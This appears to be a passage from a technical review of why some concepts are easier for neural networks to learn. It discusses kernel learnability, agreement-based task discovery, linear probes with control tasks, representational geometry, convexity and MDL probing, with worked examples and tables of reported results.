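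The learnability of a pattern is the product of its true value and the learner's prediction, averaged over all objects and training sets. It is 0 if the learner has no examples and 1 if it predicts the pattern perfectly. Simon and colleagues prove that the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal patterns add up to *n*, the number of training examples, if there is no regularization (a penalty that stops the learner from fitting the training labels exactly). With regularization, the sum is smaller.

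The four-object case shows why. The predictions are correct on the *n* training objects, which adds *n*/4 to the learnability of each pattern and *n* in total. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so the contributions of the four patterns cancel out on every unseen object. If the kernel does better on one pattern there, it must do equally worse on the others combined.

For each pattern separately, Simon and colleagues derive a learnability of λ/(λ + κ), where κ is the same for all patterns and takes whatever value makes the sum equal *n*. Suppose the eigenvalues are 4 for "always yes", 1 for "red", 1 for "large" and 1/4 for "red if and only if large". With κ = 1, the learnabilities are

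4/5 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/5 = 2,

so this is the situation after two examples. If we raise the first eigenvalue to 16, κ rises to 1.22 and the other learnabilities fall to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.17. Patterns compete for a fixed total. The result also depends on the encoding: if "rarge" replaces colour as an input, "rarge" has a learnability of 0.5 and "red" has 0.2.

The sum is exact, but the formula for each pattern is an approximation. It assumes that replacing the kernel's features with independent Gaussian random variables doesn't affect how well the learner generalizes. Simon and colleagues found that the approximation works well in experiments, but four objects are too few for it to be precise. Working through all six pairs of training objects gives learnabilities of 0.85, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.15, which again add up to 2.

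The same direct calculation gives the mean squared error over the four objects, averaged over all training sets of each size.

| Concept | No examples | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 1.00 | 1.14 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| "red and large" | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| "red if and only if large" | 1.00 | 1.38 | 1.44 | 1.64 |

The curves for "red" and "red and large" cross between the first and second examples. For "red if and only if large", the error keeps rising until the learner has seen every object. Simon and colleagues explain that such a rise can begin when the learner mistakes a pattern with a small eigenvalue for patterns it learns more readily. The table also shows that "red if and only if large" is much harder for this kernel than "red and large", although both have description length 3 in a language with "if and only if".

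Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, explain when learning curves can cross. They order the eigenfunctions from largest eigenvalue to smallest and define a concept's cumulative power as how much of it the first few account for. If one concept has higher cumulative power than another at every point in this order, it has lower relative error at every sample size. "Red if and only if large" consists entirely of the last eigenfunction, so it is harder than "red" and "red and large" at every sample size. "Red and large" contains all four eigenfunctions equally. Its cumulative power is higher than that of "red" after the first eigenfunction but lower once we include the eigenfunctions for both single properties, so neither concept has to be easier at every sample size.

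Canatar and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with the kernel of a two-layer network. Error fell faster for telling 0s from 1s than for 8s from 9s, and the theoretical curves matched the experiment closely. The eigenvalues for the two tasks were almost the same, but cumulative power rose faster for 0s and 1s. Computing cumulative power requires the labels and the kernel but no training, so a researcher can use it to predict ease of learning without circularity.

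A kernel can need a very large number of examples to learn a short rule. One such rule is parity, the concept of having an odd number of *d* given properties. Simon and colleagues derive that any rotation-invariant kernel, including the kernel of a fully connected network, needs at least 2^(*d*−1)(1 − √ε) examples to reach a mean squared error of ε when *d* is odd. With 21 properties and an error of 0.1, that is about 717,000 examples. A learner that picks the shortest rule that fits the examples would need at most several hundred, if parity takes 20 bits to express in its language.

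All these results assume that the kernel stays fixed. Simon and colleagues found that the predictions agreed well with trained networks 500 units wide, and in one experiment with networks as narrow as 20 units. But networks can change their internal features as they learn. The effective kernel then depends on the concept, and the limit on the sum of learnabilities no longer applies. For example, a concept might depend on 2 of 20 properties through "if and only if". There are 190 such pairs, and a rotation-invariant kernel treats them all alike, so with *n* examples each has a learnability of at most *n*/190. A network that adapts its features to the two relevant properties may need far fewer examples. Wolpert's theorem still applies to this network, but the eigenvalues at the start of training no longer determine which concepts it learns easily.

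### Searching for concepts that networks learn well

*Task Discovery* (Atanov, Filatov and colleagues, 2022) searches the possible labellings of a set of images for ones on which networks generalize, whereas most studies of ease of learning begin with concepts people already use. Its agreement score is the proportion of new images on which two networks give the same answer after training on the same labels from different random starting weights. A low score rules out good generalization, because the networks can't both be right where they disagree. A high score suggests good generalization but doesn't guarantee it, since both networks could be wrong in the same way.

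Atanov and colleagues used 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for training and 5,000 for testing. They represented human concepts by splitting the ten classes into two groups of five in 20 different ways. Networks trained on these labels had agreement scores of about 0.85, while those trained on random labels scored close to 0.5, which is chance. Attri and Guth found a similar contrast with 20 networks per condition. Their networks all fitted the same random labels, but as training went on, their predictions on new images became more confident and disagreed more.

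Atanov and colleagues searched for other labellings by having a separate network generate the labels and adjusting it to increase the agreement score. They found 32 labellings that scored about as high as the human concepts. These were almost unrelated to each other, and most human concepts had no close match among the labellings the search could produce. Some of the 32 seemed to depend on colour, such as one that separated images with blue sky or water from orange ones. Even labels from a network with random weights scored about 0.85.

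Atanov and colleagues made up a concept that a network learns easily but people would find very hard to discover by looking at images. An image counts as a yes if the green value of one particular pixel is above a threshold. The agreement score was 0.98, and a trained network labelled 96% of new images correctly. Its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced all the other pixels with noise, so it had learned the intended rule. For a network trained from scratch, the rule is a simple comparison on one input number, which suggests that a concept can be easy to learn because it is simple, even if it matches no human category.

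The agreement score also predicts which of two rival concepts a network will learn. Atanov and colleagues trained networks only on images where two labellings agreed, then tested them on images where the labellings disagreed. The networks tended to follow the labelling with the higher score. A version of this method lowered accuracy on the ten CIFAR-10 classes from 78% on an ordinary split of the data to 41%, and accuracy at identifying blond hair in photographs of faces from 94% to 42%. The score is a useful measure of inductive bias because it comes from separate training runs and so could have failed to predict these results.

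The scores depend on the architecture, and testing only human concepts can hide this. Across the human labellings, the scores of a convolutional network and a fully connected network had a correlation of 0.8. When Atanov and colleagues added the labellings they had discovered with the convolutional network, the correlation fell to 0.17. Concepts may therefore seem to have the same order of difficulty for two networks only because the researcher tested a narrow range of them.

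The discovered labellings matched more of the human concepts when Atanov and colleagues repeated the search with features from a network pretrained to ignore certain changes to an image, including changes of colour. One labelling grouped vehicles together despite different backgrounds. But people had chosen which changes the network should ignore, so some of this resemblance came from their choices.

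Two later methods, *The Pursuit of Human Labeling* (2023) and *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (2024), try to recover human labels in this way by searching for the labelling on which linear classifiers generalize best from pretrained features. The 2023 method outperformed a supervised baseline on one image dataset and was competitive with it on CIFAR-10.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar search with pretrained language models. The search looked for labels that the model could predict from one another, as measured by the sum of the log probabilities of each label given all the others. Simple constraints, such as that two different answers to a problem can't both be correct, ruled out giving every example the same label. On tests of truthfulness and mathematical correctness, models trained on the resulting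 labels did as well as models trained on the correct ones.

Wen and colleagues also invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked the model only which of two poems was better, and the search did no better than chance. "Mentions the sun" is a short rule and probably easy to learn from labelled examples, but the task included no hint that this was the preference.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that explicitly asking for a concept may not be enough to find it. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, all but one of the methods tested produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. These methods therefore favour the most prominent concept in the data, and their failure to find a concept is weak evidence that it is hard for the model to learn.

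## Reading a concept linearly from pretrained features

A search for labels can miss a concept that a model would learn easily from labelled examples. Researchers who already have labels for the concept can test for it directly by training a linear probe to predict those labels from a pretrained model's activations.

### How a linear probe works

The researcher chooses a pretrained model and one of its layers, runs each labelled input through the model and records that layer's activations, a list of *d* numbers h₁, …, h_d. The model's own weights stay fixed. The probe has one weight for each of the *d* numbers, plus a constant *b*, and computes the score

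w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

The probe answers yes if its score is positive and no otherwise. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and *b*. The most common method, logistic regression, converts a score *s* into a probability of yes, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), and trains the probe to raise the probabilities of the correct labels. The concept's linear decodability is the probe's accuracy on inputs left out of training. If the question has several possible answers, such as a word's part of speech, the probe computes a score for each answer and picks the highest.

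The points where the score is zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. A concept is linearly separable if some hyperplane has all the concept's members on one side and everything else on the other.

### The missing product of size and colour

Suppose a representation of the objects from the first section contains only size and colour, written as +1 or −1.

| Object | Size | Colour | Size × colour | "red if and only if large" |
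|---|---|---|---|---|
| large red | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| large blue | +1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| small red | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| small blue | −1 | −1 | +1 | yes |

A probe can read "red" by giving colour a weight of 1 and size a weight of 0. For "red if and only if large", the scores of the two members, w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b, must both be positive. They add up to 2b, so b must be positive. The scores of the other two objects, w₁ − w₂ + b and −w₁ + w₂ + b, must both be negative. They also add up to 2b, so b must be negative. No probe satisfies both conditions, and the best one gets three of the four objects right.

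If the model's features also include the product of size and colour, a linear probe can read "red if and only if large" from that feature alone. Whether a concept is linearly decodable therefore depends on both the concept and the representation.

When the raw representation also includes shape, 104 of the 256 concepts on the eight objects are linearly separable. Of the six types that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied, only types I and IV are linearly separable. One type IV concept is "has at least two of the properties red, large and circle". Yet people found type II, which includes "red if and only if large", easier to learn than type IV, as Feldman's description lengths predict.

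### Cover's counting argument

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of *N* points a hyperplane can separate. If the points are in general position in *d* dimensions, meaning that they have no special alignments such as three points on a line, the number is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Plotted by size and colour, the four kinds of object are the corners of a square, so *N* = 4 and *d* = 2. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The two exceptions are "red if and only if large" and its opposite. Adding the product as a third dimension raises the count to 16.

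A hyperplane can separate any labelling of *N* points in general position when *N* is at most *d* + 1. To fit the labels exactly, a probe must solve one equation per point, setting the score to +1 or −1. It has *d* + 1 unknowns, at least as many as there are equations, and general position guarantees a solution.

Layers with 4,096 activations are common in language models. Fitting a linear probe to 2,000 labelled examples from such a layer means solving 2,000 equations in 4,097 unknowns, so the probe can reach 100% training accuracy for "red", for "red if and only if large" and for labels chosen by coin flips. Half of all labellings of 8,194 points are linearly separable, though almost no labellings of 10,000 points are. For typical dataset sizes, perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the model represents the concept.

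A probe that fits coin-flip labels on its training set falls to 50% accuracy on held-out inputs, because the label of a new input is independent of the training data. But held-out inputs are often not entirely new. In a collection of English sentences, most of the words in the test set also occur in the training set, so a probe can score well by memorizing each word's usual label.

### Control tasks and selectivity

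Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorizing words. They created a control task by giving each distinct word a random label and using that label wherever the word appeared. For part of speech, they drew the labels from the same 45 tags as in the real task, with about the same frequencies. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

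The activations came from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One small hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on part of speech but far better at learning random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy on part of speech is weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe scored 71.2% on the random labels. Training on fewer sentences also increased selectivity for part of speech, which suggests that the real labels have a lower sample complexity than the random ones. Dropout, a popular way to limit a probe by randomly switching off some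 of its inputs during training, did not reliably help.

Hewitt and Liang also tested a harder task, identifying the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on this task and 93.0% on its control. A simpler probe, which takes a weighted sum of products of two words' activations, scored 89.0% on the task and 82.4% on the control. Even after tuning for selectivity, the most accurate probe on the real task had hidden layers, so ELMo may contain some information about sentence structure that the simpler probe can't use.

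A control task is an unnatural concept in the sense of the first section, and selectivity measures a naturalness effect. The real and random labels have the same inputs and nearly the same label frequencies, so neither explains the difference in accuracy. But the real labels also have a shorter description, because random labels must be listed word by word, and they match a distinction people make. Selectivity cannot separate the effects of these two properties.

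Another objection, from *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), is that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task. The best strategy for the control task is pure memorization, so it differs from the real task in more than whether the labels are meaningful.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a method that had seemed the most selective by other tests scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its part-of-speech score. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain information about random labels. This objection seems right, because when word identity is easy to read from a representation, any labelling that gives each word a fixed label is also easy to learn. A high control score can therefore come from the representation as well as from the probe.

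Control tasks remain standard despite these objections. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses one for part of speech, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. This inference can fail when properties are correlated. If nearly all the red objects in a dataset are large, a probe for "red" could rely on size instead and still do much better than on random labels. Ruling this out requires test objects that are red and small or blue and large. Selectivity also depends on how the researcher tunes the probe, although *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) argues that MDL probing avoids the need for this tuning.

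### Comparison with an untrained network

A layer with random weights can also make concepts linearly separable, because its units combine the inputs in many ways. If it has enough units, some weighted sum of them will equal the product of size and colour on all four kinds of object. Probing the same architecture before and after training shows how much training contributes to a concept's linear decodability.

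For this comparison, Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's representations of individual words but used untrained layers in place of those that combine words in context. Linear probes for part of speech gave the following percentages.

| Activations | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained context layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
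| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Training the context layers improved accuracy by less than one point. The first layer has the highest accuracy, and the second is hardly more accurate than random weights. But the second layer has the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to word identity being harder to read from that layer, which forces the probe to rely on other information. Whether part of speech is more natural for the first or second layer therefore depends on which score is used.

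The accuracy gap was larger for grammatical dependence. The simpler probe scored 79.9% with the untrained layers, 89.7% with ELMo's first layer and 84.5% with its second. Hewitt and Liang also describe an earlier study by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman in which trained networks had almost no advantage on part of speech unless the probe's training set was much smaller. With enough labelled examples, a probe can make up for a poor representation, so comparing representations at several training-set sizes is more informative than comparing them only at the largest.

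### The geometry of learning from a few examples

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, studied classifiers that see only a handful of examples. They took an image network trained on 1,000 categories and tested it on 1,000 others, including two mammals, the coati and the numbat. For each pair of new categories, they averaged the activations for a few images of each to get two prototypes, then assigned each test image to the nearer prototype. This classifier is a linear probe whose weights are the difference between the prototypes.

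Average accuracy was 98.6% with five examples of each category and 92.0% with one. With five examples, the same method scored 66% on raw pixels and 56% on the activations of an untrained network, and guessing would score 50%. Training made a much larger difference here than it did for part of speech in ELMo. The network had not been trained to label these categories, but its original 1,000 categories included many other animals, so frequent exposure to similar images may partly explain the high accuracy.

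Sorscher and colleagues also derived a formula for the error rate. The activations for all images of one category form a cloud of points, which they approximate as an ellipsoid in many dimensions. The error rate on images of category *a*, when the alternative is *b* and there are *m* examples of each, is approximately H(SNR_a), where H(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. The main terms of the signal-to-noise ratio are

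SNR_a = ½ × [‖Δx₀‖² + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(D_a m) + ‖Δx₀·U_b‖²/m + ‖Δx₀·U_a‖²].

The signal, ‖Δx₀‖², is the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds, divided by the squared size of *a*'s cloud, R_a². The next term compares the sizes of the clouds and is negative when *a*'s cloud is larger. This explains why a network may mistake coatis for numbats much more often than numbats for coatis. D_a, under the square root, is the effective number of dimensions in which the images of *a* vary. The last two terms measure how much the variation within *b* and within *a* lies along the line between the two centres.

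Suppose the clouds are equally large, the signal is 0.5 and neither cloud varies along the line between the centres. With D_a = 25 and one example of each category, the SNR is 1.25 and the error rate is 10.6%. Four examples of each raise the SNR to 2.5 and cut the error rate to 0.6%. Increasing D_a to 100 with one example of each has the same effect. High dimensionality helps because variation spread over many directions mostly averages out along the single direction the classifier uses.

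Now suppose the last term, ‖Δx₀·U_a‖², is 0.04. Even with unlimited examples, the SNR cannot rise above 0.25/0.2 = 1.25, so the error rate never falls below 10.6%. This limit applies to the prototype method, but a linear probe that also accounts for the shape of the clouds can do better. A concept that the prototype method classifies poorly may therefore still have high linear decodability.

The formula can explain why one concept is easier to read than another. Its terms, like the cumulative power of Canatar and colleagues, are computed from the activations and labels without training a classifier. But the probe uses the same activations and labels, so the formula's success explains linear decodability and does not independently confirm that the concept is natural.

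Sorscher and colleagues also found that different image networks tended to have trouble with the same new categories, although this agreement was weaker for older architectures. But they tested only human categories, and Atanov and colleagues' results show that such agreement can largely disappear when the test includes labellings that people don't use.

Researchers have since applied the theory to other kinds of concept. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) uses it for relations in images and finds that a stronger signal, more dimensions, or less overlap between the signal and the variation within each concept can help networks generalize. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies it to layers of the language model LLaMA-3-8B and finds patterns across layers that are specific to language models.

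*Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) reports the same geometry in vision, audio and language models. It also reports that prototype classifiers score near chance on shuffled labels, and concludes that testing on separate examples makes little difference when the sample is large. In smaller samples it can matter more, because each training example pulls its own prototype towards itself. With 2,000 randomly labelled points, this effect alone produces a training accuracy of about 92% if the points are spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, and about 59% if they vary in only 100. Held-out tests are therefore still necessary for samples of this size.

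### Convex regions in pretrained models

Researchers can also use a network's activations to test Gärdenfors's proposal that natural concepts are convex. A linear probe's yes region is always convex, because it consists of all the points on one side of a hyperplane. But a convex concept need not be linearly separable. For example, "medium-sized" is convex on a scale of sizes, because anything between two medium sizes is also medium, but no single threshold separates it from both small and large.

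Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measured convexity in two ways. For Euclidean convexity, they took pairs of inputs that a network assigned to the same class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their activations, and ran these points through the rest of the network. The score is the proportion of these points that the network assigned to that class. For graph convexity, they linked each input to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path through these links between two members of a class. The score is the proportion of inputs along the path that belong to the class.

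They prove that stretching, rotating or shifting the activations leaves Euclidean convexity unchanged. Convexity still depends on the dimensions used, as described in the first section, because replacing colour with the product of size and colour is not a stretch, rotation or shift.

Tětková and colleagues studied five types of data, using a different pretrained model for each. They first trained only a linear layer on top of each model, then fine-tuned the model by continuing to train its weights on the labelled data.

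| Data | Classes | Accuracy with linear layer only | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 46.8% | 83.6% |
| Wrist movements | 4 | 72.2% | 77.0% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 64% | 99.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 60% | 69% |
| Images of blood cells | 8 | 85.3% | 93.5% |

For every type of data, both convexity scores were high before fine-tuning and generally rose with it. Graph convexity was far above the score for random labels, which is roughly one divided by the number of classes. For blood cells, graph convexity in the final layer rose from 78.4% to 98.9% with fine-tuning. Euclidean convexity in the final layer was always 100%, but this was guaranteed, because a class with the highest linear score at two points also has the highest score everywhere on the line between them.

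Tětková and colleagues then compared each class's convexity in the pretrained model with its recall (the proportion of its members that the model identified correctly) after fine-tuning. Across all five types of data, the correlation was 0.22 ± 0.06 for graph convexity and 0.24 ± 0.06 for Euclidean convexity. Convexity therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variance in recall, though they call the association strong.

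The pooled correlation is also weak evidence about any type of data except photographs, which have 1,000 classes, while the other four types have 42 in total. Wrist movements provide only four data points, and recall barely varies among the spoken digits because the fine-tuned model was nearly perfect on them. Pooling can also create a correlation if types of data with more convex classes happen to be easier to classify. Tětková and colleagues warn that their convexity scores are not directly comparable across types, because the scores depend on the number of classes and the amount of data.

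They defined each class region as the inputs that the model assigned to the class, not the inputs that people had labelled that way. For photographs, the linear layer was wrong more than half the time, so these regions often differed considerably from the human categories. However, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, report a correlation between convexity and agreement with human behaviour in image models.

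### Recovering human labels from linear separability

If human categories are linearly separable in many representations, it may be possible to find them without labels. Artyom Gadetsky and Maria Brbić tried this in *The Pursuit of Human Labeling*, the 2023 method from the previous section. They used one representation from a network trained on the unlabelled target images and another from a separate pretrained model. They searched only among labellings that are linear in the first representation, adjusting them until linear classifiers could also predict them well from the second.

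Requiring a labelling to be linearly separable in both representations is much stricter than requiring it in one. Any hyperplane through the first representation gives a labelling that is separable there, so that condition alone allows a vast number of arbitrary labellings. But by Cover's formula, a few thousand dimensions are far too few to separate most labellings of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A labelling that is separable in both representations is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence and probably reflects something the representations have in common.

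Gadetsky and Brbić found that their search objective correlated closely with how well a labelling agreed with the human one, and their method also worked on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The later *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* uses existing pretrained models, so it doesn't need to train a new representation for each dataset.

These results are good evidence of a link between human categories and linear separability in pretrained features, but they don't explain it. People assembled these datasets by collecting images of chosen categories, which makes borderline cases rare and leaves gaps between the classes. If a pretrained model also learned from captions, human words had already shaped its features. Atanov and colleagues' search with networks trained from scratch missed most human categories, which suggests that pretraining accounts for much of the link. A fairer test would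 use images collected without categories in mind, such as frames taken at random times from a camera worn all day.

### Whether the model uses a decodable concept

A probe can read a concept from a model's activations even if the model does not use that concept. Suppose a network has features for size, colour and their product, but uses only size to classify objects as large or not. A probe can read "red if and only if large" from the product with 100% accuracy, yet setting the product to zero would not change any of the network's classifications.

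In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active when the model receives instances of the concept, and removing or changing it must affect what the model can do with the concept. For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer add without it. Probing can provide evidence about the first condition but not the second.

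This objection is serious for claims that a model relies on a concept in its own predictions, because linear decodability is not enough to show that. It doesn't affect the claim that a new classifier can easily learn the concept from pretrained features, which can be true even if the model never used those features itself. In the example, "red if and only if large" is easy to learn from the network's activations.

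Researchers can test for use by changing the activations. One method removes the direction that the probe found, replacing the activations *h* with

h − [(w · h)/(w · w)] w,

where *w* is the list of the probe's weights. The probe's score is then *b* for every input, so it can no longer distinguish members from non-members. If the model gets worse at tasks that require the concept, and removing a random direction does less damage, the model probably used that direction. But if most red objects in the data are large, the direction for "red" may include some information about size, and removing it could hurt the model for that reason. The test can also miss a concept that the model uses, because the same information may be available in another direction or a later layer.

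Another method, patching, copies an activation from one run of the model into another and checks how the output changes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines patching with probes that try to predict which activations will work when patched. The activations came from different positions in a chain of thought, the written reasoning that a language model produces before answering. Activations from earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting the position.

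To check for this, the study used two control tasks, one that gave all activations at a position the same random label and one that shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. It scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. At the layers the study focuses on, all 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had picked up more than position. The probes' labels also come from the result of an intervention, whereas labels that people assign, such as part of speech, may mark a distinction that the model never uses.

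## The code length of a concept's labels given a model's activations

Two concepts can have the same linear decodability even if a probe needs a hundred labelled examples to learn one and a hundred thousand to learn the other. MDL probing, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measures this difference by counting the bits needed to transmit each concept's labels.

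### Sending the labels in blocks

A sender and a receiver both have a model's activations for *n* inputs, but only the sender has the correct label for each input. The sender can transmit the labels with the uniform code, which ignores the activations and uses log₂ *K* bits per label, where *K* is the number of possible labels. For a yes-or-no concept, this is 1 bit per label.

A probe can shorten the code if the sender and receiver both have a copy of it. When the probe gives the correct label a probability of *p*, encoding that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. This is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5 and 3.3 bits for 0.1, so a probe that is confident and wrong makes the code longer than it would be without the probe.

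The receiver can't train a probe without labels, and the online code gets around this by sending the labels in blocks.

1. The sender and receiver agree on the type of probe, its random starting weights, how to train it, and the points t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = *n* at which blocks end.
2. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels with the uniform code.
3. Both sides train a probe on these labels. They use the same starting weights, procedure and data, so they end up with identical probes.
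4. The sender uses this probe to encode the labels up to t₂, and the receiver decodes them with the other copy.
5. Both sides train a new probe on all t₂ labels, and they repeat the process until the receiver has every label.

The total length is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations),

where the sum runs from *i* = 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. In practice nobody sends anything, and the researcher just adds up the probes' losses on each new block. The result is an area under a learning curve, with loss in place of accuracy.

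Here is an example with two yes-or-no concepts and blocks that end at labels 10, 100 and 1,000.

| Concept | Labels 1–10 | Labels 11–100 | Labels 101–1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 × 1 = 10 bits | 90 × 0.8 = 72 bits | 900 × 0.3 = 270 bits | 352 bits |
| B | 10 × 1 = 10 bits | 90 × 0.5 = 45 bits | 900 × 0.35 = 315 bits | 370 bits |

The uniform code would take 1,000 bits for either concept. A has the shorter online code, although a probe trained on 10 labels does much better on B.

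### Sending the probe first

The sender could instead transmit a trained probe and then use it to encode all the labels, but the probe's exact weights take many bits to send. The main probe in Voita and Titov's experiments has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and more than two million weights, which would take about 66 million bits at 32 bits each. The uniform code needs only about 5.1 million bits for all the labels in that dataset.

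The variational code makes this affordable by specifying each weight only as precisely as the labels require. The two sides agree beforehand on a prior distribution α over the weights. Training then produces a distribution β over the weights in place of exact values, and the code length is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)],

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the activations and label for input *i*, and the average E is over weights θ drawn from β. The first term measures how far β departs from the prior and is the cost of the probe. The second is the average cost of the labels. Training minimizes the sum of the two.

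If the prior for a weight is a standard normal distribution, specifying a value of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes 3.3 bits, and specifying it with a standard deviation of 0.01 takes 6.6 bits. A weight that can keep its prior distribution takes no bits. Voita and Titov used a prior that removes unneeded units during training, so their method also shows how large a probe the concept requires.

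### Real labels, random labels and untrained layers

Voita and Titov tested both codes on the language model ELMo with 950,028 words labelled for part of speech. They compared these labels with Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which each distinct word has a fixed random label. Code lengths are in kilobits (thousands of bits).

| ELMo layer | Labels | Accuracy | Online code | Variational code |
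|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | part of speech | 93.7% | 173 | 163 |
| 0 | random | 96.3% | 302 | 267 |
| 1 | part of speech | 97.5% | 96 | 85 |
| 1 | random | 91.9% | 515 | 470 |
| 2 | part of speech | 97.3% | 115 | 103 |
| 2 | random | 89.4% | 717 | 612 |

In layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the part-of-speech labels, yet the code for the random labels is much longer. This layer represents each word without its context, which is enough to determine the random label but not always the part of speech. But the probe needs many examples to memorize the random labels, and the errors it makes along the way lengthen the online code. In layer 1, the part-of-speech labels take an average of 0.10 bits per word and the random ones 0.54. The variational probes for that layer shrank to hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for part of speech, compared with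 272 and 260 for the random labels.

Voita and Titov then repeated the comparison with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. For layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random labels with eight of the probes, while code length was shorter for the real labels with all ten. They call accuracy wrong in those eight cases. This assumes that part-of-speech labels should score better than random ones, which is doubtful for a layer without context.

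Their test of random seeds is more convincing, because it doesn't require assuming an answer. With one seed, accuracy on part of speech was higher for layer 1 than for layer 2 (97.48% vs. 97.31%), and with another it was lower (97.38% vs. 97.48%). The code lengths for the two layers were clearly different with all five seeds. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) cites ordinary probes' sensitivity to their settings as a reason to use MDL probing instead.

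Code lengths still depend somewhat on the probe. Across the ten probes, the online code for part of speech in layer 0 ranged only from 163 to 173 kilobits, but the code for the random labels ranged from 275 to 438. The random labels took more bits with every probe, but the ratio varied from 1.7 to 2.7.

Voita and Titov also compared trained ELMo with a version whose context layers had random weights. The table gives code lengths in kilobits for part of speech and for phrase type, such as noun phrase, on a larger dataset.

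| Labels | Code | Layer 0 | Untrained layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech | online | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| part of speech | variational | 483 | 273 | 209 |
| phrase type | online | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| phrase type | variational | 1,181 | 877 | 603 |

Trained layers gave shorter codes than untrained ones on nearly all the tasks. An exception was the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the variational code was 56.8 kilobits with trained layer 2 and 54.3 kilobits with untrained layer 2.

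The online and variational codes mostly rank representations in the same order, but they disagree on the size of the differences, although Voita and Titov conclude that the two codes agree. For phrase type, going from layer 0 to trained layer 1 shortens the online code by 579 kilobits, and the untrained layer achieves 12% of that reduction. With the variational code, the untrained layer achieves 53% of the corresponding reduction. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier had earlier found that variational codes for images were far longer than online ones. A study of how much pretraining contributes to a concept should therefore report results from both codes.

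### Why the ranking depends on the size of the dataset

In the worked example, A has the shorter code for 1,000 labels, but after 100 labels, A's code is 82 bits long and B's is 55. In the third block, A's code grows by 0.05 bits less per label than B's, so it takes another 540 labels to make up the 27-bit difference. A researcher would therefore conclude that B is the more natural concept for the model if they stopped before label 640, and A if they stopped after it.

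Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) raised this objection to MDL probing in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. They compared representations for learning one concept, but the same reasoning applies to comparing concepts learned from one representation. In both cases the code length is the area under a loss curve up to *n* labels, so the ranking can change with *n* if the curves cross, as it did for average accuracy.

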